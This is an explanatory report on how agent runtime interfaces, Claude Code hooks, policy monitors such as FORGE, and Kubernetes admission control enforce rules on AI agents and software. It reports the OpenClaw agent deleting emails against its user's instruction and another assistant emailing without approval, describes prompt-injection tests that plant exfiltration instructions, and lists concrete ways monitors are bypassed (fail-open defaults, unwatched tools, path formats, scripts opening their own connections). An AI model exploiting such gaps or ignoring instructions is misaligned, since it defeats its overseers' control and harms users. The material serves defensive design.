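# How open-source runtime interfaces become de facto rules for AI agents

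## What is a runtime interface, and how can it act as a rule?

A runtime is the software that executes a program and gives it access to files, networks and other services. An interface is the agreed set of messages and fields that two pieces of software use to communicate. A program must use the runtime interface to request anything it cannot do alone, and the runtime may be able to inspect and refuse the request. When thousands of organizations adopt the same interface, its design determines which limits any of them can put on the programs they run. These limits are de facto rules because widely used software imposes them in practice, whether or not a law does. AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by taking actions through software over several steps, now work through such interfaces, many of them open source. The ways people can oversee agents depend heavily on how those interfaces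 work.

### Sending an email

Suppose a user asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to answer a message in Gmail. The model produces only text, so to send the reply it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function sends mail, and its arguments are the recipient, subject and body. The agent program, which is the software that passes information to the model and carries out its tool calls, reads the request and contacts Google's mail service.

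The agent program can wait after reading the request and before contacting Google. An enforcement point is a place in the software that holds an action until a decision arrives, and then allows, changes or refuses it. A policy engine is the program that applies written rules to a description of the action and returns the decision. It may run on a different computer, and in simple cases a person who clicks "approve" makes the decision instead.

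Until August 2026, Claude could check a mailbox and summarize what needed attention, but it could not send a reply (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Drive*). Now it can, and *Use Google Workspace connectors*, an Anthropic help page, describes the checks on sending. By default, Claude needs the user's approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, which reduces these requests, Claude can send the message without approval unless an automated check flags it as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions. Google has its own enforcement point, because a company's administrator may have to approve Claude as a trusted application before it can connect, though that decision covers the whole application rather than individual emails.

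In February 2026, Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for approval. It started deleting anyway, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, and Yue, unable to stop it by phone, ran to the computer that was running it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explained that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more, and that the instruction was lost in the process. If that is right, the rule existed only as words in the model's input. An enforcement point for deletions would have held each one for approval even after the instruction was lost.

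In August 2026, Instinct, an AI personal assistant, sent an innocuous email from the account of the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without checking first, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*. Stanton disconnected it from the mailbox, and its operator later made changes to prevent some actions. It is unclear from the entry whether Instinct had no point at which the email could be blocked, or had one that nobody had switched on.

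### Four ways an interface acts as a rule

An interface's design limits what anyone can enforce there. It determines which actions pass through the interface, what facts it carries about them, which answers it accepts, and what happens when no answer comes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, illustrates all four. It offers hooks, which are points in an agent program where the operator's own code runs. At the most relevant hook, PreToolUse, that code runs before a tool call takes effect.

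A rule written at an enforcement point affects only the actions that pass through it, which are called mediated actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the PreToolUse hook in Claude Code can run on every tool call except the one that ends a conversation. But if the user types a file's name after an @ sign, Claude Code inserts the file's contents while building the prompt, without a tool call, so a hook that guards file reading never runs. Blocking that route takes a separate setting. Operators can also create gaps by filtering too narrowly. For example, a hook that watches only the tool named Bash never runs on Windows machines without a program called Git Bash, because shell commands there go through a tool named PowerShell. An interface is a chokepoint when the relevant actions must pass through it and it can block them. A check on an agent's email function is not a chokepoint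 for email if the agent can also run shell commands and send the message with another program.

A rule can test only the facts that the interface passes to it. To forbid mail to outsiders, for example, a company needs the recipient's address. If the interface passes only the function's name, the company must either block all mail or allow all of it. Claude Code gives the hook the tool's name and its arguments. Many tools reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agent programs to tools and data. For these tools, Claude Code 2.1.274 added a field that records where the definition of the tool's server came from, such as the user's settings or an installed plugin. Anthropic tells operators to base trust on that field and not on the server's name. The format of a fact can matter too. Claude Code expands file paths to their full form before the hook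 runs, so an abbreviated path can't evade a rule. On Windows, however, the path contains backslashes, so a rule that looks for forward slashes never matches and the call proceeds.

A runtime interface limits the answers a hook can give. Claude Code's PreToolUse hook can return "allow", "deny", "ask", which refers the question to a person, or "defer", which pauses the agent so that another program can collect an answer. It can also change the arguments, so a rule could remove an outside address from a message and allow the rest. When hooks disagree, the order of precedence is "deny", "defer", "ask", "allow". Without "ask", an operator would have to either release a doubtful message or block it, even though it might be useful. Claude Code ignores "defer" in an interactive session and logs a warning. A hook that runs after an event cannot prevent it, so Claude Code's FileChanged hook can report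 that a file has changed but cannot block the write.

A check can crash, time out or go missing. Software fails open if it then allows the action, and fails closed if it refuses. Claude Code's hooks fail open by default on most events. If an operator mistypes the path to a checking script, the script never runs and the tool call continues through the ordinary permission steps. A script that exits with code 1, the Unix convention for failure, doesn't block the call either; code 2 does. If a company has Claude Code send each request to a policy engine on a server and the connection drops, the action goes ahead. Since version 2.1.295, an operator can set "onFailure" to "block" so that any of these faults stops the action.

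Failing closed has a drawback too, because a broken mail checker then stops the mail. Whoever sets the default chooses between failing open and failing closed for every operator who never opens the settings. Defaults also determine what an agent can do without approval when nothing is broken. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that in Claude's Gmail connector, functions that only read start out on "Always allow" and those that write or delete start out on "Needs approval".

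### Lessig's argument and the objection to it

The idea that software design can act as a rule long predates AI agents. Its best-known advocate, the legal scholar Lessig, makes the case in a January 2000 essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*. The argument starts from the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, which move data between networks without identifying what the data contain or who sent them. This makes it hard for governments to trace speech to a speaker or to block one type of content. Engineers can change that by adding systems on top of the protocols to supply the missing information. A digital certificate, for example, could confirm only that a visitor is an adult, or it could also disclose the visitor's name and address. Which version gets built depends on the incentives of the people who write the code, so Lessig concludes that when a government stays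 out, private interests make the choice.

The certificate resembles the tool call in the Gmail case because somebody chose each message's fields in advance, and everyone who later writes a rule has to work with them.

Many who replied to Lessig agreed that code constrains people but disputed the comparison with law. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) argues that software is a distinct kind of regulator. It runs without further human involvement, it prevents acts that law would punish afterwards, and programmers can make its rules as intricate as they like. Those rules can depend only on facts the programmer chose beforehand. Two neighbors can settle a dispute without regard to the law, but they cannot ignore a program that has already assigned the disputed thing to one of them. But an attacker who replaces the program gains all the control its author had, and one wrong bit can break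 the program completely. Grimmelmann also cites Tim Wu, who described software as a tool people use to evade legal regulation.

Runtime interfaces can leave room for discretion, so one part of this account is out of date. Grimmelmann held that software could not, because no human mind stands between the facts and the result. An interface that accepts "ask" lets a person decide, and Claude Code can also hand the decision to a second AI model, which can weigh a request that no fixed rule anticipated. This flexibility makes the result less predictable for the operator, as Anthropic acknowledges in its warning about Auto mode.

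A more basic doubt is whether "rule" is the right word. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, hold that a norm guides conduct only where people can still disobey it. One example in the literature of control that leaves no such option is a golf cart whose GPS keeps it on the path. Ződi and Bódig doubt that code will replace law and expect a shifting balance between different ways of controlling behavior.

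The objection carries weight in the case of agents, but it applies more to the operator than to the agent itself. An agent cannot get past a refused tool call, at least by that route, but the check is an item in a settings file that the company running the agent can misconfigure, replace or never turn on. How easily someone can decline the check depends on which settings they control. A programmer who uses Claude Code can turn off hooks in their own settings, but not those an administrator has installed through Anthropic's managed settings. "De facto rule" therefore describes the check's effect, and the description holds only as long as the people who can remove the check leave it in place.

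### Who can change the interface

In *The Limits in Open Code*, Lessig (1999) tells the story of the French government wanting the browser company Netscape to alter SSL, the protocol that protected web transactions, so that the government could decrypt them. Netscape could do little to help because it had released its browser's source code, and users who disliked a French version of SSL could substitute another. Lessig concluded that open code is harder for a government to regulate than closed code, but acknowledged that a change such as the wide use of digital certificates could make regulation easier even where the code is open.

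A footnote to the story distinguishes SSL, an open standard that Netscape did not control, from the browser's code, which was also open. An open specification is a published description of an interface that others can implement. Open-source code is a working program that its license lets anyone read, modify and redistribute. A closed product can follow an open specification. It can also have a published interface that outsiders may connect to but, as Lessig notes, cannot modify.

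Whether a standard binds anyone is separate from whether it is open. A de facto standard is a design that most people in a field use because their partners, suppliers or customers use it. A legal standard applies because a statute or a regulator requires it. Lessig also distinguishes coordinating standards from regulating standards. Coordinating standards, such as driving on the right, make an activity possible, and few people have any reason to break them. Regulating standards, such as speed limits, restrict the activity for some further purpose, and many people want to break them. A runtime interface can do both. Companies adopt it so that their software will work with everyone else's, and it also brings in a point where an agent's actions can be refused.

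Four older interfaces, from data centers, cars and factories, show how differently these properties combine:

- Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of servers, is open source under the Apache 2.0 license. Its admission control stage checks requests to change what is running.
- Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, has the same license. Anyone may alter either program, and no law obliges a company to use them.
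- AUTOSAR is a specification for the software inside cars, written by a consortium of carmakers and suppliers. Anyone can read it, but the consortium attaches conditions to commercial use.
- OPC UA, through which factory machines exchange data and commands, is an international standard, IEC 62541, and has several open-source implementations. Despite the official number it is voluntary, until a law or a customer's contract calls for it.

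## What can a check at an interface enforce, and what can it never enforce?

The theory of these checks began around 1970, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and had to assume that one of them might write a program to get around the controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described a mechanism for this case, the reference monitor. It checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. In this report's terms, a reference monitor is an enforcement point together with its policy engine, and "monitor" below means that pair.

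Anderson required that the monitor run on every attempt, that no program be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. If it is too large for that, nobody can know whether it runs every time and works correctly. Anderson's example of failure was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write anything outside that area, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

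In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the name "complete mediation" for the principle that a system must check every access to every object. Their text, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a security course, extends this to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers are most likely to forget it. They also distrusted saved decisions, and said that a system that remembers an approval to save time must update it when the permission changes. An "always allow" setting for an agent's tool is a saved decision of this kind. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing what is allowed, because a mistake in such a list tends to block something and people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden lets something through and may go unnoticed.

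### Safety properties

A monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements still can't enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in a different run. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

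More exactly, a rule P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has a finite beginning σ′ that no continuation can repair:

¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that ¬P(τ) for every run τ that starts with σ′.

Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, where it allows every step. A file read moves it to a "file read" state, where it allows everything except a send. The monitor needs to store only one bit, however long the run.

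A monitor cannot enforce the rule that a seller must deliver once a customer has paid. However long the customer has waited, the seller could still deliver, so the monitor can never establish that the seller has broken the rule. It can enforce a weaker rule that, after payment, the seller may do nothing except deliver, but the seller can obey that by doing nothing at all. For an agent, "never email a customer's data" has the form of a rule that a monitor might enforce, while "always tell the user when something went wrong" does not, because refusing actions cannot make an agent tell the user anything.

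A single run can't show whether a program has broken the customer-data rule, because whether a message reveals anything about a file depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different. Monitors meant to stop leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as the one against sending after reading, and also stop messages that contain nothing from the file. Schneider's theory does not count this as an error, since ruling out extra runs never breaks a safety property. Even a monitor that halts everything would count as enforcing the rule, so knowing that a monitor enforces a rule doesn't tell us how much useful work it allows.

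### Monitors that change actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) requires a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A sound monitor lets out only behavior that obeys the rule, and a transparent one preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys it. The paper compares edit automata, which can halt a program, suppress its actions and insert actions on its behalf, with monitors that can only halt it. Edit automata can enforce every reasonable safety property and some rules that are not safety properties.

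Under the payment rule, for example, the monitor holds back a payment from the customer's program until the seller delivers, then releases the payment and the delivery together. If the seller never delivers, the monitor never releases the payment. Nobody outside ever sees a payment without a delivery, even though the monitor can't predict whether the seller will deliver.

This works only if the program keeps running while the monitor holds its action. An agent usually waits for the result of one tool call before choosing the next, so a monitor that held a call would have to return a fake result or leave the agent waiting. Editing a single call is more practical, as when a Claude Code hook changes the arguments.

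### The visibility and control limits

The results so far assume that the monitor receives every relevant step. Schneider warned that meeting this assumption takes a lot of work, because there may be many ways to send a message, some deep inside the system, and the designer has to find them all and include them in the definition of "send".

Let s be a history of everything an agent has done, and let o(s) be what the interface shows of it. When a monitor at the interface decides whether to allow the next action, its answer can depend only on o(s) and on what the interface shows of that action. Suppose that two histories s and t look the same, so that o(s) = o(t), and that the next action also looks the same after both. The monitor must then give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot exactly enforce a rule that allows the action after s and forbids it after t. More memory doesn't help,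 because the monitor can store only what the interface has shown it. A more intelligent policy engine, even a person or a second AI model, doesn't help either unless it has another source of information.

If an action does not pass through the monitor, the monitor can prevent it only by stopping an earlier action that does. For example, if an agent runs a script that opens its own network connection, a monitor on tool calls can block the script from starting, but it cannot block the connection once the script is running.

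Control engineers found both limits in the 1980s. In the supervisory control theory of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, a supervisor watches a system's events and can disable some of them. Let L be the set of event sequences that the system can produce, and let K be the sequences that the rule permits, along with all their beginnings. K is controllable if the supervisor can disable every event that leads from a permitted sequence in K to a forbidden one in L. Feng Lin and Wonham added a second condition, observability. If two permitted sequences look the same to the supervisor, any event that the rule permits after one must also be permitted after the other whenever the system can produce it there. A supervisor can enforce exactly K if and only if K is both controllable and observable.

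When a rule fails the test of controllability, the designer can always fall back on the single largest part of K that passes. With observability, there may instead be several compromises, none more permissive than the others, and someone has to choose which harmless actions to give up.

Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating the actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. The standard example of the second kind is the passage of time. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file" is a safety property, but as Schneider had noted, no monitor can enforce it by halting a program, because time still passes after the program stops.

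### A thousand emails

The visibility limit can keep a monitor from detecting violations. In a hypothetical example, a company forbids its agent to send email outside the company after reading a customer file. The agent ends 1,000 runs by sending an external email, and in 50 of them it first read a customer file through a script. The interface exposes neither the script nor the read, so the monitor cannot distinguish those 50 runs from the other 950.

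| What the monitor does | Harmless emails stopped (of 950) | Forbidden emails sent (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Allows every email | 0 | 50 |
| Blocks every email | 950 | 0 |
| Blocks half of them at random | about 475 | about 25 |
| Is shown that a script ran, and blocks email after any script | 50 | 0 |
| Is shown the read itself, and blocks email after it | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the company can only choose which errors to make. Blocking everything is the better choice if one forbidden email does more than 19 times as much harm as one lost harmless email, since 950 divided by 50 is 19. The fourth row assumes that the agent ran scripts in 100 of the runs, including all 50 that read a customer file. That crude signal removes most of the unnecessary blocking, even though the monitor still cannot detect what the scripts did. The company enforces the rule exactly only in the last row,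 where it changes the interface without improving the policy engine.

Asking a person to approve all 1,000 emails would help only if that person could find out about the file some other way.

### Rules over sequences of tool calls

Several 2026 papers apply this theory to AI agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses nearly the same example, in which reading a database is harmless but reading it and then sending an external email may be a leak. The paper defines a rule as a function that takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organization, and returns a probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the function ignores the path, so an agent with permission to read the database and send email could leak the data. The paper is conceptual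 and reports no experiments.

A simple way to take an agent's earlier steps into account is to keep one sensitivity level for the whole session. Chris Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) do this in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (the result on safety properties is Fred Schneider's). Every file or record has a level from "public" to "restricted". When the agent reads something more sensitive than the session's current level, the session rises to that level and never comes down. Above a certain level, the system refuses any tool that sends data out. In one demonstration, an agent reads public documents, queries employee salaries, and can then no longer upload anything to the cloud.

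Their system also checks, before a session starts, whether the tools the agent has requested may be used together. They tested every pair of the 16 policies that governed their 32 tools. A strict mode, which requires each tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, blocked 79.2% of the pairs. A looser mode, which only keeps sensitive data from leaving, blocked 42.5%. In strict mode, the email policy was incompatible with every other policy. These percentages cover every possible pair, including many that nobody may need, so they do not measure how much real work the system would prevent. They do suggest that a rule becomes imprecise when its only record of the past is a single sensitivity level.

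FORGE, the monitor presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), keeps much more of the history. It builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results that records which events may have influenced which. Operators write rules in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. One rule marks an event as tainted if it depends on untrusted input or on another tainted event, and a similar rule tracks secrets. A third denies any external message that is both tainted and secret. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee that a forbidden action never runs assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the recorded facts are accurate. These two assumptions correspond to the control and visibility limits discussed earlier.

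In a small first test, an agent summarized a document containing planted instructions to send top-secret files to an attacker. With only a written warning in its prompt, the agent sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, no attack succeeded, and the agent still completed its ordinary task every time. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the rules.

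The larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. Palumbo and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times each, on an agent built on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a defense.

| Added defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
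|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the permitted tools from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checks where each action and its arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE's graph assumes that each message from the model depends on everything the model has read, so a single untrusted document taints every later message. The rules in the first FORGE row rely on the graph alone, and they blocked most of the useful work. The rules in the last row use finer information. They check whether the user requested the effect and where the recipient's address came from, and they nearly doubled the number of completed tasks while letting through only slightly more attacks. The simple tool filter still completed more tasks than either set of rules, and some companies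 might accept its 3.1% attack success rate.

The benchmark counts some attacks as successes even if the agent only attempted the attacker's action. Excluding the attacks that FORGE fully blocked lowers the figure in the last row from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written reply to the user, which did not pass through the monitor. Code that writes directly to a network socket also bypasses the monitor.

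In FORGE's tests, the check itself took very little time. With 32 agents running at once on airline customer-service tasks, the monitor's median decision time was 0.19 milliseconds. On AgentDojo, though, the average run grew from 5.93 seconds to 7.70 seconds with the more permissive rules and 10.18 seconds with the stricter ones. Part of the added time came from agents trying again after a refusal. Retries could also help. On the airline tasks, the average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because a refusal with an explanation often led the agent back to actions the airline's rules allowed, although one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse.

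FORGE's rules treat each fact as true or false, but whether a document contains personal data is often a classifier's guess. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with such guesses. In their example, file A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance. The agent runs A through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time, merges the result with B and prepares to send it to an outside vendor. If A's sensitivity, B's sensitivity and the tool's failure are independent, the chance that sensitive data from A survives redaction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%. But the tool might fail only on sensitive files, which would raise the chance that A's data survives to 0.1. If those failures also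 never coincide with B being sensitive, the chance of a leak reaches its maximum of 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. A company that blocks at 30% would stop the message under the worst-case calculation but send it if it assumed independence.

The exact worst-case risk takes too long to compute for large histories, so the check uses a faster approximation that is proven never to underestimate it. The test covered 197 command-line runs and 377 runs of tool-using agents, with randomly generated probabilities. A run counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, whether or not any data would have leaked. The check caught every violation, as the proof guarantees. The main finding is that it rarely overblocked on problems small enough to solve exactly, where at least 98.3% of what it blocked was a violation. It added an average of 221 milliseconds for the command-line runs and 303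 for the others, compared with about one second and seven seconds for an earlier method.

Over long runs, the worst-case figure can climb toward 100% even when each risk is small, and the monitor would then block nearly everything or keep asking a person. The method also needs an advance description of how each tool passes data along. This is easy for a command that copies a file, but agents commonly write their own Python or Bash scripts as they work, and Solko-Breslin and colleagues concede that nobody can describe those beforehand.

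## How did Kubernetes admission control become the place where cluster rules are enforced?

Kubernetes runs programs across a group of computers called a cluster. Developers package each program in a container with the files it needs, and Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods. To start a pod, a developer sends a description of it to a central program, the API server, which saves the description in a database called etcd. Another part of Kubernetes then picks a computer in the cluster, called a node, and a program on that node starts the containers. If a pod fails, Kubernetes can replace it automatically.

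Both people and Kubernetes's own components make changes by sending requests to the API server. Admission control is the stage where the server can edit or refuse a request before saving anything. It became the usual place to enforce a cluster's rules because almost every change passes through it, and because the earlier stages check who is making the request but not the settings inside it.

### A request for a privileged container

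Suppose a developer called Dana asks for a pod with a privileged container. An ordinary container has limited access to its node. A privileged one can do nearly anything there, so whoever controls it can reach the data of every other program on the node. The Kubernetes documentation puts admission after the permission checks and before storage, which gives this order:

1. **Authentication.** The API server establishes that the request comes from Dana.
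2. **Authorization.** The server checks that Dana may create pods in this namespace, which is a named section of the cluster. It does not look at the pod's settings. Sable, in *PodSecurityPolicy Deprecation*, sums this up as "a Pod is a Pod is a Pod".
3. **Mutating checks.** These can edit the description, for example to fill in a missing default.
4. **Schema validation.** The server confirms that the edited description is well formed.
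5. **Validating checks.** These can accept or refuse the pod but cannot edit it.
6. **Storage.** The server saves the description, and a node can start the pod.

If any check refuses the request, it fails and Dana gets an error. A mutating check may approve a pod that another mutating check then changes, so Kubernetes advises operators to put firm rules in validating checks, which see the final version.

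### The review message and the reply

Some checks are part of the API server. An operator can add others by registering a webhook, which is the address of an outside program that receives every request matching a filter. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* sets out the message that the server sends, called an AdmissionReview. For Dana's request, the main fields would be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
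| `uid` | A random identifier for this check |
| `operation` | `CREATE` (the others are `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `CONNECT`) |
| `resource` | `pods` |
| `namespace` | The section of the cluster where the pod would run |
| `userInfo` | Dana's username and groups |
| `object` | The whole description of the pod, including `privileged: true` |
| `oldObject` | Empty here; for an update, the version already in the cluster |
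| `dryRun` | `false`; `true` marks a trial request that the server will not save |

The reply must repeat the `uid` and set `allowed` to true or false. A refusal can include a status code and a message for the user, such as 403 and "Privileged containers are not allowed". The reason given in the documentation's sample refusal is that it is Tuesday and the user's name starts with A, so operators can clearly choose their own grounds for refusal. A mutating webhook can also return a list of edits, and any webhook can attach warnings, even to a request it allows.

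A company can use these fields to allow privileged containers for one team, in one namespace, from one approved source of images. But the message doesn't include Dana's earlier actions, so a checker must keep its own history to enforce a rule about a sequence of actions.

The reply also has no option to request human approval, like the "ask" that Claude Code's hooks can return. The server waits ten seconds by default, which is too short for most human approvals, so a person has to approve the exception beforehand and leave a record that the checker can look up. One built-in check for container images sends the checker notes that users attach to a pod, such as a ticket number for an emergency exception. Kubernetes does not verify these notes, so the checker has to confirm that the ticket exists.

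### When the checker does not answer

If the checker crashes or exceeds the time limit, the API server follows the `failurePolicy` setting. With "Ignore", the webhook fails open, and the server admits Dana's privileged pod unless another check rejects it. With "Fail", the webhook fails closed, and the server rejects every request that matches the filter, including harmless ones.

Failing closed is especially risky here because Kubernetes repairs itself through the same server. Suppose the checker runs as a pod in the cluster, its filter covers all new pods, and its only copy crashes. Kubernetes tries to start a replacement, but the server rejects it because the checker is down and can't approve it. An administrator then has to delete or change the webhook's configuration. This is possible only because the server never sends changes to webhook configurations to webhooks for approval, an exemption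 that later turned out to be a weakness.

The Kubernetes design document *KEP-5793* recommends "Ignore" while an operator introduces a new webhook. The server counts the requests it lets through because a checker failed, so an operator who monitors that count can at least find out that the rule has lapsed.

### What passes unchecked

Read requests bypass admission control, so admission controllers cannot block them, according to the Kubernetes documentation. Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. If Dana's role includes permission to read them, no admission rule can limit that to working hours or require a reason. The company can only change the permission. Admission control also cannot enforce the previous section's rule against sending data after reading a file, because it receives neither the read nor the message that a running program later sends.

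Admission control examines a pod's description, so a program with harmless settings can still steal data once it runs. New rules also don't affect pods that are already running. In a reply to official US guidance, the Kubernetes project pointed out that its pod security checks apply only when someone creates a pod. If a company bans privileged containers on Tuesday, those that started on Monday keep running until something replaces them.

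Operators can also leave gaps in the filter, much as a Claude Code hook that watches only Bash misses PowerShell:

- A webhook can select objects by their labels, which users often write themselves. Kubernetes warns that users can then skip the check by changing a label.
- A filter for deployments, which are objects that keep a set number of pod copies running, does not match requests to a deployment's separate "scale" address. A limit on the number of copies would miss changes that arrive there.
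- The same object may be available through several versions of the interface. A filter set to "Exact" catches only the versions it lists, while "Equivalent" catches the others too.

Anyone who can write directly to etcd bypasses the API server and all its checks. The US agencies whose guidance appears below warn that write access to etcd could amount to full control of the cluster. Admission control is therefore a chokepoint for changes only while firewalls and certificates keep everything except the API server out of etcd.

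### The first built-in policy and its failure

When Kubernetes 1.0 came out on 10 July 2015, its only way to restrict a pod's settings was an experimental check that blocked some security fields, according to Kubernetes' *PodSecurityPolicy*. OpenShift, Red Hat's container platform, already had a fuller mechanism. Developers proposed a stripped-down version for Kubernetes, discussed it for nine months and merged it in February 2016 under the name PodSecurityPolicy. The admission check that enforced it followed in May, in time for version 1.3.

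An administrator wrote policies, then used the permission system to decide whom each one applied to. Sable, writing for the project's security group, reports that this confused nearly everyone who tried it. The cluster could admit a pod if either its creator or the account it would run under had permission to use a policy that allowed it. Even if Dana had access only to a strict policy, the privileged container got in if the pod's account could use a lax one. It was also hard to tell which policies applied in a given case.

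PodSecurityPolicy failed closed so broadly that it refused every pod when no policy existed. Before turning it on in a working cluster, a company had to write policies for all its programs. It could not find out in advance which programs it had missed, because there was no audit mode, in which the server lets pods through but records which ones it would have refused. For these reasons the project could never turn the feature on by default. Because it stayed optional, developers tested it too little, and changes elsewhere in Kubernetes often broke it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing whatever nobody has approved, but here that approach kept many operators from using the check at all.

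The project deprecated PodSecurityPolicy in version 1.21, in April 2021, and removed it in 1.25. The project had found that most users needed only two or three policies, so the replacement, Pod Security Admission, has three fixed levels. Privileged allows everything, Baseline allows a pod with default settings but blocks the most dangerous options, and Restricted follows current security advice. Baseline and Restricted would both block Dana's pod. An administrator picks a level for each namespace with a label. The administrator can first have the server only warn users or write to the audit log, then have it refuse pods once the warnings stop.

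The old check, PodSecurityPolicy, blocked every pod until someone wrote a policy, which discouraged people from using it. Its replacement, Pod Security Admission, has been on by default since version 1.23, but it allows everything where nobody has chosen a level, so it may have no effect in many clusters. Kubernetes' *Enforcing Pod Security Standards* calls namespaces without any configuration "significant gaps" in a cluster's security.

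### Webhooks and rules in CEL

By the time the project gave up on PodSecurityPolicy, companies with more complicated rules could use outside checkers instead. Sable names K-Rail, Kyverno and Gatekeeper, which connects Open Policy Agent to Kubernetes. These tools allowed the project to keep the built-in replacement simple. The general interface, the AdmissionReview message, outlasted the specific policy the project had designed.

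An outside checker can use information that the API server lacks, for instance by scanning a container image for known security flaws before letting the pod start. The Kubernetes project describes several ways this goes wrong even when the admission stage works properly. A scan can take an unpredictable amount of time, which delays new pods just when a busy service needs them. The scanner's information can also be wrong or incomplete. It may block an image because it contains a flawed copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library, even though the program uses a different library, or it may examine only the operating system's packages and miss a flaw in the program itself.

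More recent versions let operators write rules that the API server evaluates itself, in a small language called CEL (Common Expression Language). No message leaves the server, so there is no outside program to crash. The design document for KEP-5793 includes this rule against privileged containers:

`!object.spec.containers.exists(c, c.securityContext.privileged == true)`

The part after the exclamation mark is true if at least one container in the pod is privileged. The exclamation mark reverses the result, so the request passes only if no container is privileged.

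However, the rule checks only the main list of containers. A pod can also have init containers, which run before the main ones, and ephemeral containers, which people add for debugging. Kubernetes keeps these in separate lists, so a pod with a privileged init container could pass. When the Kubernetes project announced the feature, its example joined all three lists before checking them. The message includes all three lists in both cases, so catching these containers depends on whether the person writing the rule knows to check them.

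### Policies that an administrator cannot delete

Webhook configurations and CEL policies are normally objects inside the cluster, so they do not exist until someone creates them. A new cluster, or one recovering from a lost database, can therefore accept requests before its rules are active. Anyone with enough permission can also delete these objects. No webhook or ordinary policy can prevent the deletion, because Kubernetes exempts these objects from such checks so that administrators can recover from a broken checker.

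Kubernetes 1.36, released in 2026, introduced an experimental solution called manifest-based admission control. The operator puts policies in files on the API server's disk, and the server loads them before it accepts any requests. Nobody can view or change these policies through the API. They also apply to changes to other policies, so a company can use a file to block the deletion of any policy labeled "protected". An administrator can correct a mistake in that file on disk, so recovery no longer depends on exempting policy changes from admission control.

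Kubernetes (2026) promoted the feature to beta on 26 August in version 1.37, the current release. The feature is now available by default, but it does nothing until an operator supplies the files. The Kubernetes release calendar lists version 1.38 for 16 December.

According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, an API server does not start if a manifest file is invalid. If someone introduces an error later, the server logs it and keeps using the last valid version. The policies cannot refer to anything stored in the cluster, because they must work before the database is available. Large clusters often run several API servers, and each reads its own files. If an operator updates the files on only two of three servers, the same request may succeed or fail depending on which server receives it.

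According to the announcement, cluster administrators cannot remove these policies, "accidentally or otherwise". This is true for administrators who work only through the API, but someone who can edit files on the server's machine can still remove a policy or restart the server without the feature. The change moves power over the rules from cluster administrators to the people who control the underlying machines. If a company rents its cluster from a cloud provider, those people may work for the provider.

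Under the same design document, the API server also stops sending six kinds of review request to webhooks from version 1.37. Parts of a cluster use these requests to check whose access token they have received or whether a user may perform some action, so a webhook that refuses them can lock everyone out. Operators can restore the old behavior for about a year. The project then plans to make the change permanent, though it may add another option if enough people need one.

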